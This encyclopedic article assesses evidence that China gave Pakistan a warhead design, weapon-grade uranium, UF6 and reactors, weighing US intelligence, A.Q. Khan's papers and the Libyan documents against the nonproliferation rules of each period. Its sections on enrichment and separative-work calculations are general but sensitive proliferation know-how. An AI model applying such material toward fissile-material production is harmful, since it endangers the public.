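# Chinese assistance to Pakistan's nuclear weapons and reactor programmes

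## The rivalry with India and the rules on nuclear trade

China has supplied Pakistan with nuclear technology since the 1970s, some of it, by many accounts, in secret. It has openly built nuclear power stations there. American officials and the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan have claimed that China also gave Pakistan weapon-grade uranium and the design of a warhead it had tested in 1966. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state firm sold Pakistan magnets for the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the same month as India. The Chinese government denies that it ever helped with the weapons. Much of the American record is still secret, and the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington that collects declassified government documents, warned that questions about the origins and extent of the relationship might stay open for many years.

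### India as a shared adversary

China and India fought over their Himalayan border in the autumn of 1962, and the Indian army lost badly. Pakistan had been in dispute with India over Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Pakistan saw the Indian defeat as a chance to gain territory by force while India was demoralised. Pakistan and China settled their border in 1963, and American analysts later dated their alliance from that year.

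Fighting between India and Pakistan began in April 1965 in the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on the border, and grew by August into a war over Kashmir that neither side won. The United States, which had equipped much of Pakistan's army and air force, stopped selling weapons to both countries. This hurt Pakistan more, since India had other suppliers. China then became Pakistan's main source of arms. Washington considered returning to its former role, but its embassy in New Delhi reported in 1966 that even friendly Indian officials could not accept this (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*). Pandalai's *Recounting 1965* (2015), an Indian study of the war's diplomacy, lists the sealing of Pakistan's friendship with China among the war's consequences for Pakistan.

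In December 1968, State Department analysts wrote that Pakistan's military had apparently let the Chinese examine its American F-104 fighters, in violation of its agreement with the Pentagon, and that China had been generous with interest-free loans to Pakistan. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan outright, and East Pakistan became the independent state of Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, wanted a nuclear bomb from the start, and India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, made getting one urgent. The arms trade between China and Pakistan has continued. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *Pakistan’s arms imports ‘grow 66pc with Chinese help’* (2026), reported a Stockholm institute's finding that China supplied 80 per cent of Pakistan's imported arms in 2021–25, up from 73 per cent in the previous five years.

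The case that China gave Pakistan nuclear help because of India is good but circumstantial. No public document records a Chinese leader deciding to give Pakistan a bomb in order to constrain India, and the National Security Archive calls the origin of the nuclear relationship a matter of speculation. In 1991 the US embassy in Beijing summarised the Chinese position, which was that Pakistan's nuclear programme was basically "defensive" and a "check" on Indian ambitions in the region, which China also opposed. Chinese officials also denied that China had assisted the programme.

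China may also have helped Pakistan for money. The Congressional Research Service, in *China* (2026), cites a 1983 US intelligence estimate that attributed China's sales of uninspected nuclear material from 1981 onwards mainly to a shortage of hard currency. This explanation fits China's sales of uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa, with which it had no alliance, better than its help to Pakistan. Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, published the declassified parts of a 1983 estimate and noted that the analysts thought Pakistan might be a special case because of the alliance.

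### What a bomb needs

A fission bomb needs a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. In practice, that material is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Countries make the two by quite different methods.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon-grade material is enriched to about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Engineers then dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.

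Pakistan tried to acquire both reprocessing equipment and centrifuges. It contracted with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, in Punjab, where China would later build power reactors. The French drastically slowed their work in 1978 under American pressure. By June 1979 American diplomats were briefing the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, on both efforts.

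A gas centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that spins at very high speed. Operators feed it with uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a uranium compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures. The spin pushes the gas outwards, and the slightly heavier molecules that contain uranium-238 collect near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. The machine draws off a richer stream and a poorer one. A single pass changes the mixture very little, so engineers link many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage feeds its richer stream to the next. The rotors have to turn for years without wearing out their supports. In many designs a ring magnet at the top holds the rotor upright without touching it, so a shipment of these small magnets could alarm a government.

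Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 190 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. One kilogram of 4 per cent reactor fuel takes about 5. A new enrichment programme therefore faces years of building and repairing machines before it has enough for a weapon. A gift of highly enriched uranium would let a country skip that wait for its first bomb or two, and its weapon builders could work with real material while the centrifuges were still failing. The country would still need its own plant to make more bombs after that.

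A weapon design that another country has already exploded also offers some of the confidence of a test without the explosion. In an implosion weapon, conventional explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once, and a small unevenness can ruin the result. A country that develops such a device alone can test the explosives and electronics separately, but it cannot be sure the whole device works without a nuclear explosion. For Pakistan, a test would have risked renewed American sanctions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter's administration waived the sanctions that American law required, on the condition that Pakistan did not test.

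Even if China did give Pakistan a bomb design and the uranium for a first weapon, Pakistan still needed more than a decade to turn them into an arsenal. In July 1982 US intelligence agencies estimated that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, and another five to ten plutonium weapons. Burr points out that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987 and had none that a fighter aircraft could actually deliver until 1995.

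### The rules for suppliers

The main treaty in this area, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX.3 as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it held its first test in October 1964. India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty, had not tested by that date, so it classes them as non-nuclear-weapon states regardless of what they have built since.

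Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The wording is broad enough to cover blueprints and advice as well as hardware. The ban on assistance applies to any non-nuclear-weapon state, inside or outside the treaty, so it covers Pakistan, which has refused to sign.

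Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The article does not specify how much of the importing country's nuclear industry must be open to inspection, and most of the later argument over Chinese reactors is about that question.

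Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors monitor one plant or shipment and the material that comes out of it. Under full-scope safeguards, which the NPT requires of its non-nuclear-weapon members, they monitor all the nuclear material in the country. Item-specific safeguards allow Pakistan to run a Chinese power reactor under inspection at Chashma and an uninspected plutonium reactor at Khushab, also in Punjab. Defenders of such reactor sales argue that the inspected reactor contributes nothing to the bomb. Critics usually reply that imported fuel leaves more of Pakistan's own uranium for military use, and that engineers who learn at the inspected plant can work at the other.

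In 1971 a group of NPT members that supplied nuclear goods began to meet under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what Article III.2 meant in practice. Three years later the Zangger Committee settled on the weaker standard for exports to countries outside the treaty: the buyer had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on those goods and any material they produced, and re-export them only on the same terms. The United Nations (2005) circulated a committee paper for the treaty's review conference that still applied this standard and listed full-scope safeguards only among the ideas under discussion.

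India's test in May 1974 led to the creation of a second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Strulak (1993), the Polish diplomat who chaired its 1992 meeting, recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the major exporters, including France, which had not joined the NPT, met in London from 1975 in response to the test. By 1977 fifteen countries had agreed on a set of guidelines, but they could not agree to require full-scope safeguards, and the NSG then did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak blames commercial interest, because some members did not want stricter terms than their competitors. Others adopted the requirement on their own, including Canada in 1976 and the United States in 1978.

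The 1991 Gulf War revived the group, because its members discovered how much of Iraq's weapons programme they had supplied. At Warsaw on 3 April 1992 they finally adopted the stricter rule. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not authorise exports of items on the group's control list to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless an agreement in force puts all that state's present and future peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. The members made an exception for items essential to the safe running of existing plants and another, later known as the grandfather clause, for existing agreements and contracts. They wrote the rule into the guidelines the next year.

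The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government carries them out through its own export laws. The U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Meet, Discuss Bush Proposals* (2004) describes members' adherence as voluntary. A member that ignores the rule breaks a political promise, but no court or inspector can hold it to account. In Warsaw the members appealed to every other exporting country to adopt the same policy, but they could not bind outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) listed twenty-seven participating countries, which did not include China.

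### What China had joined, and when

China spent the 1960s and 1970s outside all of these arrangements. It denounced the NPT as another unequal treaty, under which the great powers kept their arsenals and denied them to everyone else. A State Department report of 1998, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, found that in those decades China did not oppose the acquisition of nuclear weapons by new states. It came in by stages:

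- China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026). Its agreement for safeguards on some of its own civilian plants entered into force in 1989.
- It acceded to the NPT on 9 March 1992, a date that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) records because Britain is one of the treaty's depositaries. In an accompanying statement China described its policy as one of not helping other countries to develop nuclear weapons.
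- It became a full member of the NSG on 10 June 2004, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals* reported. Five weeks earlier it had agreed to sell Pakistan another reactor.

These dates determine which rules applied to each transfer. If China gave Pakistan a warhead design and HEU in the early 1980s, it broke no treaty that it had joined. In January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang declared at a White House banquet that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. A later transfer would have contradicted him, but American officials never got a written assurance about future conduct. IAEA membership also does not by itself oblige a country to put safeguards on its exports.

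China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, so help to an uninspected enrichment plant in 1995 could have breached both Article I and Article III.2. Whether the magnet sale did so depends on how far the Chinese state was responsible for it and on how the magnets are classified. For reactors, the key date is June 2004, when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Until then it had promised only to put the reactors it sold under safeguards, and had never agreed to require inspection of Pakistan's other nuclear facilities.

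| Date | What China supplied or promised | Standing of the claim | China's commitments at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 and 1976 | Spoken consent to help Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion, then a conditional promise of weapons technology | Alleged: US intelligence, in Burr | None |
| 1977 | Offers of fuel services and technical help for the KANUPP power reactor in Karachi | US State Department report, in National Security Archive | None |
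| Early 1980s | Warhead design | Alleged: US intelligence called it a possibility in 1983 | None |
| Early 1980s | Weapon-grade uranium | Alleged: A.Q. Khan | None |
| 1986 | Agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation | Confirmed: both governments signed it | IAEA |
| By January 1992 | Sale of the first Chashma power reactor | Confirmed: China reported the export in 1995 | IAEA |
| 1995 | Ring magnets for centrifuges | Sale generally accepted; Beijing's role disputed | IAEA, NPT |
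| 1996 | Special industrial furnace and other deals | Alleged: press reports and leaked intercepts; completion of some deals unclear | IAEA, NPT |
| May 2004 | Agreement on a second Chashma reactor | Confirmed | IAEA, NPT; NSG a month later |
| After June 2004 | Further reactors at Chashma | Confirmed; compliance with NSG rules disputed | IAEA, NPT, NSG |

US intelligence analysts and Khan, who had very different reasons to speak, both say that China helped Pakistan towards a weapon as a matter of state policy. China (1995) maintained in its national report to that year's NPT conference that it had never assisted another country's weapons programme or exported enrichment technology, and that its nuclear trade was peaceful and open to inspection. Pakistan's officials and scientists credit the bomb to their own laboratories, and some add that China learned about centrifuges from Pakistan.

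## The case that China armed Pakistan as state policy

The American view that China had helped Pakistan did not depend on Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the laboratory that received the assistance. US intelligence analysts worked from what agents and diplomats could collect at a distance, and US officials had not yet seen Khan's narratives when Smith and Warrick reported them in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* (Washington Post, November 2009).

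### What American intelligence learned

Soon after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, the State Department's intelligence bureau began to ask whether China might help Pakistan and other countries get the bomb. Its experts thought China was short of resources and "cautious and indecisive" about giving such help, but they saw "reasons for continued concern". According to a summary of these reports reprinted in Strategic Study India's *Will Communist China Give Nuclear Aid* (2016), the CIA acquired information in the late 1970s "suggesting and later confirming" Chinese help with weapon design.

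Confirmation seems to have taken some years. In September 1979 Charles Van Doren, of the US arms control agency, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme, according to the National Security Archive. Three months later the CIA sent the White House a top-secret paper, *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (1979). Its analysts had some soft evidence but no hard evidence, and they called the "precise nature and extent of this cooperation" uncertain. The CIA blacked out most of the soft evidence before releasing the paper, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came from an agent, an intercepted message or gossip.

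By December 1982 the US embassy in Beijing had "suspicions" that China was giving Pakistan "weapons-related know-how". Chinese officials told the Americans that they helped no country to develop nuclear weapons, but the embassy could not get an unequivocal answer about Pakistan. The embassy also reported that China's reactor market might bring American companies billions of dollars in contracts. On 21 December senior officials in Washington met to discuss nuclear cooperation with China and argued over the intelligence paragraph that the CIA had supplied. According to a CIA participant's account, *21 December SIG on Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China* (1983), opponents of cooperation wanted the paragraph strengthened and supporters wanted it weakened. The CIA's representatives insisted on quoting published intelligence word for word and declined to discuss the evidence behind it.

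A month later the intelligence agencies issued a joint special estimate on China's nuclear exports. According to the main findings on Pakistan, which Burr quotes, the analysts believed that China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. They also raised the "possibility" that China had supplied a "fairly comprehensive package" of "proven" design information. For a nuclear weapon, "proven" normally means that somebody has exploded one like it. Pakistan had not tested anything, so a proven design had to come from abroad. The CIA redacted the passage that explains why the analysts thought China might have supplied the package.

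In a June 1983 briefing paper, State Department officials reported "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was actively developing a nuclear weapon. Dawn's *China Pakistan ties US releases papers* quotes their finding that China had assisted the programme in producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core, and "possibly" in designing a device. Paul Wolfowitz, then the department's senior official for East Asia, treated the assistance as fact the following January, when he wrote to a superior that a planned Chinese statement was meant to settle the concern arising from "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan".

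Anonymous officials went much further than these papers. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks nuclear exports, drew on them for *A New China Syndrome*, published more than ten years before Khan's account. They said American intelligence discovered in 1983 that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon with a yield of about 25 kilotons, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. American agents had even learned the catalogue numbers of some parts. US officials built a model of the bomb and showed it to Pakistani diplomats, and weapons experts ran the design on computers and found it completely reliable.

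If the officials described the computer modelling correctly, the Americans had something close to the drawings themselves. One account of how they got them has circulated for years. An old copy of Wikipedia's *A. Q. Khan* quotes the Washington Post as reporting that American agents secretly searched Khan's luggage on a foreign trip in the early 1980s and found a drawing of a bomb that must have come from Beijing. That story also rests on unnamed officials. The caution in the State Department paper of June 1983 does not refute it, since the discovery may have come later that year, or the paper may have been written without access to it.

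The same officials confirmed to the Wisconsin Project that China had given Pakistan enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs. The declassified record gives this claim much less support. Burr's account of the 1979 review and the 1983 estimate mentions no shipment of highly enriched uranium, and the State Department's phrase about the "production" of fissile material suggests help with plants or feed material more than a delivery of finished metal. The officials who spoke to Smith and Warrick said the United States had known of the transfer for decades and had once privately confronted the Chinese, who denied it. Washington never raised the matter in public or tried to punish China directly for it.

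The Reagan administration had reasons to stay silent, since it was arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan and courting China against the Soviet Union. It also knew how close its two partners were. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that senior CIA officials warned in 1982 that if the United States sold Pakistan its most advanced fighter radar, the Pakistanis would probably share it with China. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and others thought that refusing the radar would make Pakistan less willing to listen on nuclear matters. The administration would therefore have welcomed a finding that China was innocent, which makes the opposite finding harder to dismiss as propaganda.

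American intelligence still had large gaps. The CIA's *China: Nuclear Export Policies and Practices Since 1 January 1984* (December 1985) described the agency's information as "fragmentary and often contradictory". Its analysts sometimes learned of a proposed deal but never whether it went through, and they could not be sure they knew of every deal. Such intelligence can establish that China helped Pakistan, but it is a poor guide to quantities and dates, for which almost everyone relies on Khan.

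### Khan's account of the bargain

On 10 December 2003, as Pakistani investigators closed in on him, Khan wrote his wife a letter by hand, telling her that Pakistan had cooperated with China for fifteen years. He wrote that China had supplied "drawings of the nuclear weapon", 50 kilograms of enriched uranium, ten tons of natural UF6 and five tons of UF6 enriched to 3 per cent. He said it had also helped the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), the rival of his own Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), to set up a UF6 plant, a reactor for making plutonium and a reprocessing plant. He added that Pakistan had built a centrifuge plant for China at Hanzhong.

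Khan told the story at greater length in other papers. *China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed* (Jha, 2009) summarises the Washington Post's report on them. By his account, Mao Zedong and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto struck the deal in 1976. When Mao died that September, Khan went to the funeral in Beijing with Agha Shahi, the foreign secretary, and a third Pakistani official, and they worked out the details there. Khan said that over several days he briefed three senior men in China's nuclear weapons programme, Liu Wei, Li Jue and Jiang Shengjie, on how European centrifuge designs could help China's lagging enrichment effort. In the letter he calls Liu a minister and the others vice-ministers. China's foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions about them.

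Khan took part in the funeral talks, but no published account places him at the meeting between Mao and Bhutto, and his version of what they agreed is secondhand. Bhutto met Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that August, after the visit to Mao. According to *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, Bhutto described his conversation with Mao but avoided anything sensitive. The American estimate of 1983 independently places a Chinese commitment in 1976, which supports Khan, but the analysts' words "hedged and conditional" describe something looser than the settled bargain he describes.

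Smith and Warrick reported, from accounts Khan gave two decades later, that in 1982 a Pakistani military C-130 transport plane left Urumqi in western China with enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs, packed in five stainless-steel boxes. The plane also carried the design of a simple weapon that China had already tested.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier unrelated to A.Q. Khan, dates the delivery to 1981 in *Eating Grass* (2012), the fullest history of the programme by a Pakistani insider. Milan reproduces the passage in *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program*. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and many of Pakistan's centrifuges crashed. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, concluded that either an air raid or an accident could wreck the programme. He sent A.Q. Khan and Lieutenant-General Syed Zamin Naqvi to ask China for bomb-grade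 material and designs. Pakistan then received 50 kilograms of HEU and the design for CHIC-4, the warhead China tested in 1966.

The brigadier's account gives details missing from A.Q. Khan's letter, including the general's name and Zia's reasons. But it is only partly independent of Khan, because the brigadier quotes the letter and Khan's other writings in support. Israel attacked Osirak in June 1981, so a request in the second half of that year could well have led to a flight in 1982, which would reconcile the apparently conflicting dates.

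Accounts differ on why China let Pakistan keep the uranium. In the version that the brigadier takes from Khan, Pakistan stored it until 1985. By then KRL could enrich its own, and Pakistan offered to return the loan. China replied that "the HEU loaned earlier" was now a gift, in gratitude for Pakistan's help with centrifuges, and KRL quickly made the metal into cores for two weapons. In the longer narrative that Jha quotes, Khan writes that the Chinese minister "gifted" the uranium "upon my personal request". Both versions flatter Khan, because they attribute the gift to his centrifuge work or his persuasion.

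Khan's dates for the rest of the programme are not fully consistent either. He claimed in his private papers that the Chinese UF6 enabled his laboratory to begin producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982. According to *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood 2009), he said on Pakistani television in 2009 that it had reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983. He also said that he had written to Zia on 10 December 1984 that the weapon was ready and that Pakistan could detonate it at a week's notice. If the Chinese uranium lay in storage until 1985, that weapon must have had a Pakistani core. Burr judged that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987, so Khan's claim to Zia looks premature.

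The UF6 has attracted less attention than the 50 kilograms of HEU, though it could in principle have yielded more weapon-grade uranium. Khan's colleagues were struggling to make the gas, which centrifuges need as feed. If his tons are metric and the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, as in the earlier example, then by the standard formula ten tons of natural UF6 would yield about 30 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, and five tons at 3 per cent would yield about 100 more. Starting from the 3 per cent gas would also have cut the work needed for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium by more than half, from about 190 separative work units to about 80, a large saving for a laboratory whose machines kept breaking. At 25 kilograms per bomb, the gift of HEU was enough for two bombs, and the gas could in principle have provided for about five more.

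Khan's claim about PAEC concerns the plutonium side of the programme, which he did not run. He knew the gossip in a small, quarrelsome establishment, but he did not witness his rival's dealings with China. He had also spent years belittling PAEC, and saying that its reactor and reprocessing plant came from China served that purpose. The State Department's finding that China helped with fissile material is consistent with his claim, but the quoted sentence does not identify any plant.

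### Why Khan wrote, and how far to trust him

Khan meant his letter to his wife to reach others and protect him from the government. He told her to contact Simon Henderson, a British journalist formerly of the Financial Times, and "give him all the details", and to have a Dutch business associate find a newspaper reporter. He also claimed that he had hidden proof, which somebody would release to the public and the press. He believed that the government meant to make him a scapegoat and might "try to get rid of me" to hide what it had made him do with Iran, Libya and North Korea.

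In early 2004 Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, questioned A.Q. Khan about sales of nuclear technology abroad, and he wrote a long statement in his defence. He then took the blame on television, saying the sales had begun "at my behest", according to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and confined him to his house. In the private statement, however, Khan had argued that his foreign dealings were mainly Pakistani policy and served to keep up friendships with countries that had helped Pakistan.

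Khan passed the papers to his family, and they reached Henderson, who had corresponded with him for years. Rediff's *Pak had nuke links with Iran, North Korea, says A Q Khan* reported that a newspaper journalist obtained a copy of the letter in 2007. Henderson described it in the Sunday Times in September 2009 and gave the Post a larger set of papers for its story that November. In 2011, Fox News published several of them in full, along with an ISI report on Khan that Western intelligence agencies had received after Pakistan refused to let them question him. The ISI report does not mention China or North Korea.

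In *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis compared the released papers with the Post's reporting. The papers included the letter's inventory, with the 50 kilograms, but not the details of the 1982 flight or the sentence in which China turns the loan into a gift. Those apparently come from a separate five-page summary of dealings with China that Khan wrote and Henderson had shown to the Post. Outsiders can therefore read the list of goods in Khan's own words, but they depend on the two reporters who saw the summary for the aircraft, the boxes and the loan.

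Many people doubt Khan's account in these papers, though his authorship is not seriously disputed. Lewis argued in *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that readers should treat Khan as a suspect trying to protect himself and restore his reputation. Everything in the papers tends to show that he acted with the approval of senior officials and for Pakistan's benefit. A secret agreement between heads of government suits this defence well, because it makes the nuclear barter a national policy that Khan merely carried out.

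Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, identified what looks like a convenient error in Khan's account. Khan had claimed that he sent centrifuge parts to Iran on official orders, after an Iranian delegation came to Pakistan in 1989 or 1990 to collect promised bombs. International inspectors had established that his network met Iranians in Dubai in 1987 and began to supply them then, before the supposed orders. Albright and Brannan also thought Henderson was too close to Khan, his source, to be neutral. When the Post published its story on Iran, Khan told reporters it was a "pack of lies", although the Post had based it on his own statement.

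Another of Khan's stories is implausible. He wrote that a North Korean general's superior had told him that Russia gave North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of all the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955. Historians who have used the Soviet archives have found no trace of such a transfer. The story suited Khan because he could say that North Korea already had bombs and that he had therefore done no harm there.

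These failures do not straightforwardly discredit Khan's claims about China. In the disputed stories, he shifts blame from himself to others, and no independent evidence supports him. On China, the United States had concluded in 1983 that Beijing was helping with fissile material, and American officials had told outsiders about the HEU while Khan was still a national hero. Khan was also vain, claiming in his 2004 statement that Pakistan could "never—repeat never" have become a nuclear power without him. He therefore had little reason to invent a delivery of ready-made bomb material from abroad, which would make his own work look less necessary. He did have reasons to embellish the circumstances, and these may have shaped his story of the grateful Chinese minister.

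### The design papers from Libya

Libya provided the only physical evidence. In late 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his weapons programmes, and Libyan officials handed IAEA inspectors bomb drawings and instructions in two plastic shopping bags from an Islamabad clothes shop. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) draws on interviews with officials and experts who knew the contents of the documents, which American, British and IAEA specialists had examined. The documents described an implosion bomb similar to one that China had tested in the 1960s. US officials had believed since the early 1980s that China had helped Pakistan with bomb design, but the scale of the transfer surprised the weapons experts.

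The main documents were entirely in English and only some of the accompanying pages had Chinese text, so the common name "Chinese-language papers" is a little misleading. The stronger link to China is a set of handwritten notes that Albright and Hinderstein (2005) described in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya*. The note-taker wrote in English during lectures by Chinese weapons experts, dated the notes and named the experts. The notes seem to come from the early 1980s. They include jibes at Munir Khan, the chairman of PAEC, so Albright and Hinderstein inferred that the listeners worked for his rival, A.Q. Khan.

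A forger who wanted to incriminate China might copy a design and add some Chinese characters, but would be less likely to invent Pakistani engineers disparaging a competitor in the margins of their lecture notes. Officials also told Warrick and Slevin that Chinese experts seemed to have gone on advising Pakistani scientists for several years, which would not fit a one-off leak by a corrupt official.

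The chain of evidence still has gaps. The papers were photocopies of photocopies, mixed with articles from the open American literature, and a few important parts were missing. The middleman who brought them to Libya had covered his tracks, and the European official who had studied the question called the connection to Khan's network indirect. The Arms Control Association wrote only that, "from some accounts", Khan had sold a weapon design. Khan wrote that if the Libyans had papers with his laboratory's name on them, they must have got them from his associates or from old suppliers. These gaps do not affect the evidence that the design was Chinese, which is based on what the papers contain rather than how they reached Tripoli.

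The papers also don't show what Pakistan did with the design. Albright told the Post that they appeared to contain nothing about the weapons Pakistan built, and the device in Pakistan's first test in 1998 was more modern than the design. Governments still keep the papers secret, so the public has only descriptions of them. Two Western weapons specialists who had read them told the Los Angeles Times (*A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, 2005) that the papers ran to hundreds of pages and would be an excellent starting point for anyone trying to build a warhead.

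### Whether Chinese leaders ordered it

If a foreign military aircraft landed at Urumqi and left with 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, it is very difficult to believe that China's top leadership had not agreed. The material evidence could, in theory, also fit a transfer by a faction. The National Security Archive's editors suggested in 2004 that "elements in the Chinese military", which had a powerful voice in nuclear matters, might have decided to help Pakistan, and officers may well have been the keenest supporters of the idea. But in the early 1980s no Chinese firm or army unit traded in weapon-grade uranium on its own account. State plants produced it for state weapons, and 50 kilograms was enough for two warheads in a fairly small arsenal.

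The length of the cooperation supports the same reading. Khan described a guesthouse at his laboratory for Chinese experts, who came in teams for weeks at a time, and visits by a minister and two vice-ministers. The American analysts dated China's consent to 1974 and a qualified commitment to 1976, years before any delivery that they or Khan describe. A plan that lasted that long survived changes of leadership in both countries. Mao died in September 1976, and Zia overthrew Bhutto the following July. Mao's approval cannot by itself explain a shipment in 1982. If the shipment took place, Deng Xiaoping's government chose to make it while China was opening to the West and seeking American reactor technology.

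If Chinese officials told Pakistan in 1985 to keep the uranium they had lent it, as Khan claimed, they renewed the help after Premier Zhao's declaration of January 1984. That would be stronger evidence of state policy than the original shipment, because China could have undone the gravest part of the transfer simply by asking for the metal back. The only source for the 1985 decision is Khan's unpublished summary.

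Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* reported in 2009 that Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use. An act without precedent needs better evidence than an ordinary one, but it is also the sort of act that a government would not leave to subordinates.

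### The alleged test of 1990

Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary who had earlier designed nuclear weapons, has claimed that China tested a Pakistani device at its own test site in 1990. He cited the weapon's design, conversations with Chinese nuclear experts, and the speed of Pakistan's response to India in May 1998, when it tested seventeen days after India's first explosion that month.

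The speed is weak evidence. Khan said that he could have detonated a weapon at a week's notice from the end of 1984, and even if that date is several years too early, Pakistan had plenty of time to prepare before 1998. The conversations might be good evidence, but nobody else can check them. China carried out underground tests in 1990 that foreign seismic stations could detect, but seismic records show the size of a blast, not who built the device. To settle the question, investigators would need Chinese or Pakistani records, or debris that escaped from the test.

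Khan's papers count slightly against the claim of a test on Chinese soil. In December 2003 he was looking for facts that would frighten his government, and he listed drawings, uranium, gas and Chinese help to his competitors. A test in China would have been more startling than any of these, but he left it out. PAEC could have arranged one without telling him, though he claimed to know about its other dealings with China. Albright and Brannan also note that Pakistan had little weapon-grade uranium in 1989 and 1990, so a test would have used up a good part of its stock unless China supplied the core.

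According to Warrick and Slevin, US intelligence concluded that China's early help with the weapon appeared to have ended in the 1980s. But in late 1992 American officials were uneasy about China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programs". That description could cover a joint test, but also much smaller activities, such as visits by technicians. On the present evidence, the claim of a joint test is possible but unproven, and the relationship can be described without it.

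### Grading the transfers

In the table, a transfer is documented if specialists from more than one government have examined papers that record it, well attested if at least two sources with separate access describe it, and alleged if the only evidence is one source or hearsay.

| Transfer | Main support | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle, 1974–76 | US estimate of 1983; Khan | Terms unknown; Khan was not at the leaders' meeting | Well attested as to a commitment, alleged as to its terms |
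| Warhead design, early 1980s | Libyan papers; US officials; Khan; Feroz Hassan Khan | Papers still secret; route to Libya unclear | Documented |
| 50 kg of HEU, 1981 or 1982 | Khan; unnamed US officials; Feroz Hassan Khan | No public document or sample; details from an unpublished summary | Well attested |
| 15 tons of UF6 | Khan's letter | No second source for the amounts | Alleged, and plausible |
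| Help with PAEC's UF6 plant, reactor and reprocessing | Khan's letter; general US finding on fissile material | Khan was a rival, not a participant | Alleged in detail |
| Test of a Pakistani device, 1990 | Reed | No published record; Khan does not mention it | Alleged |

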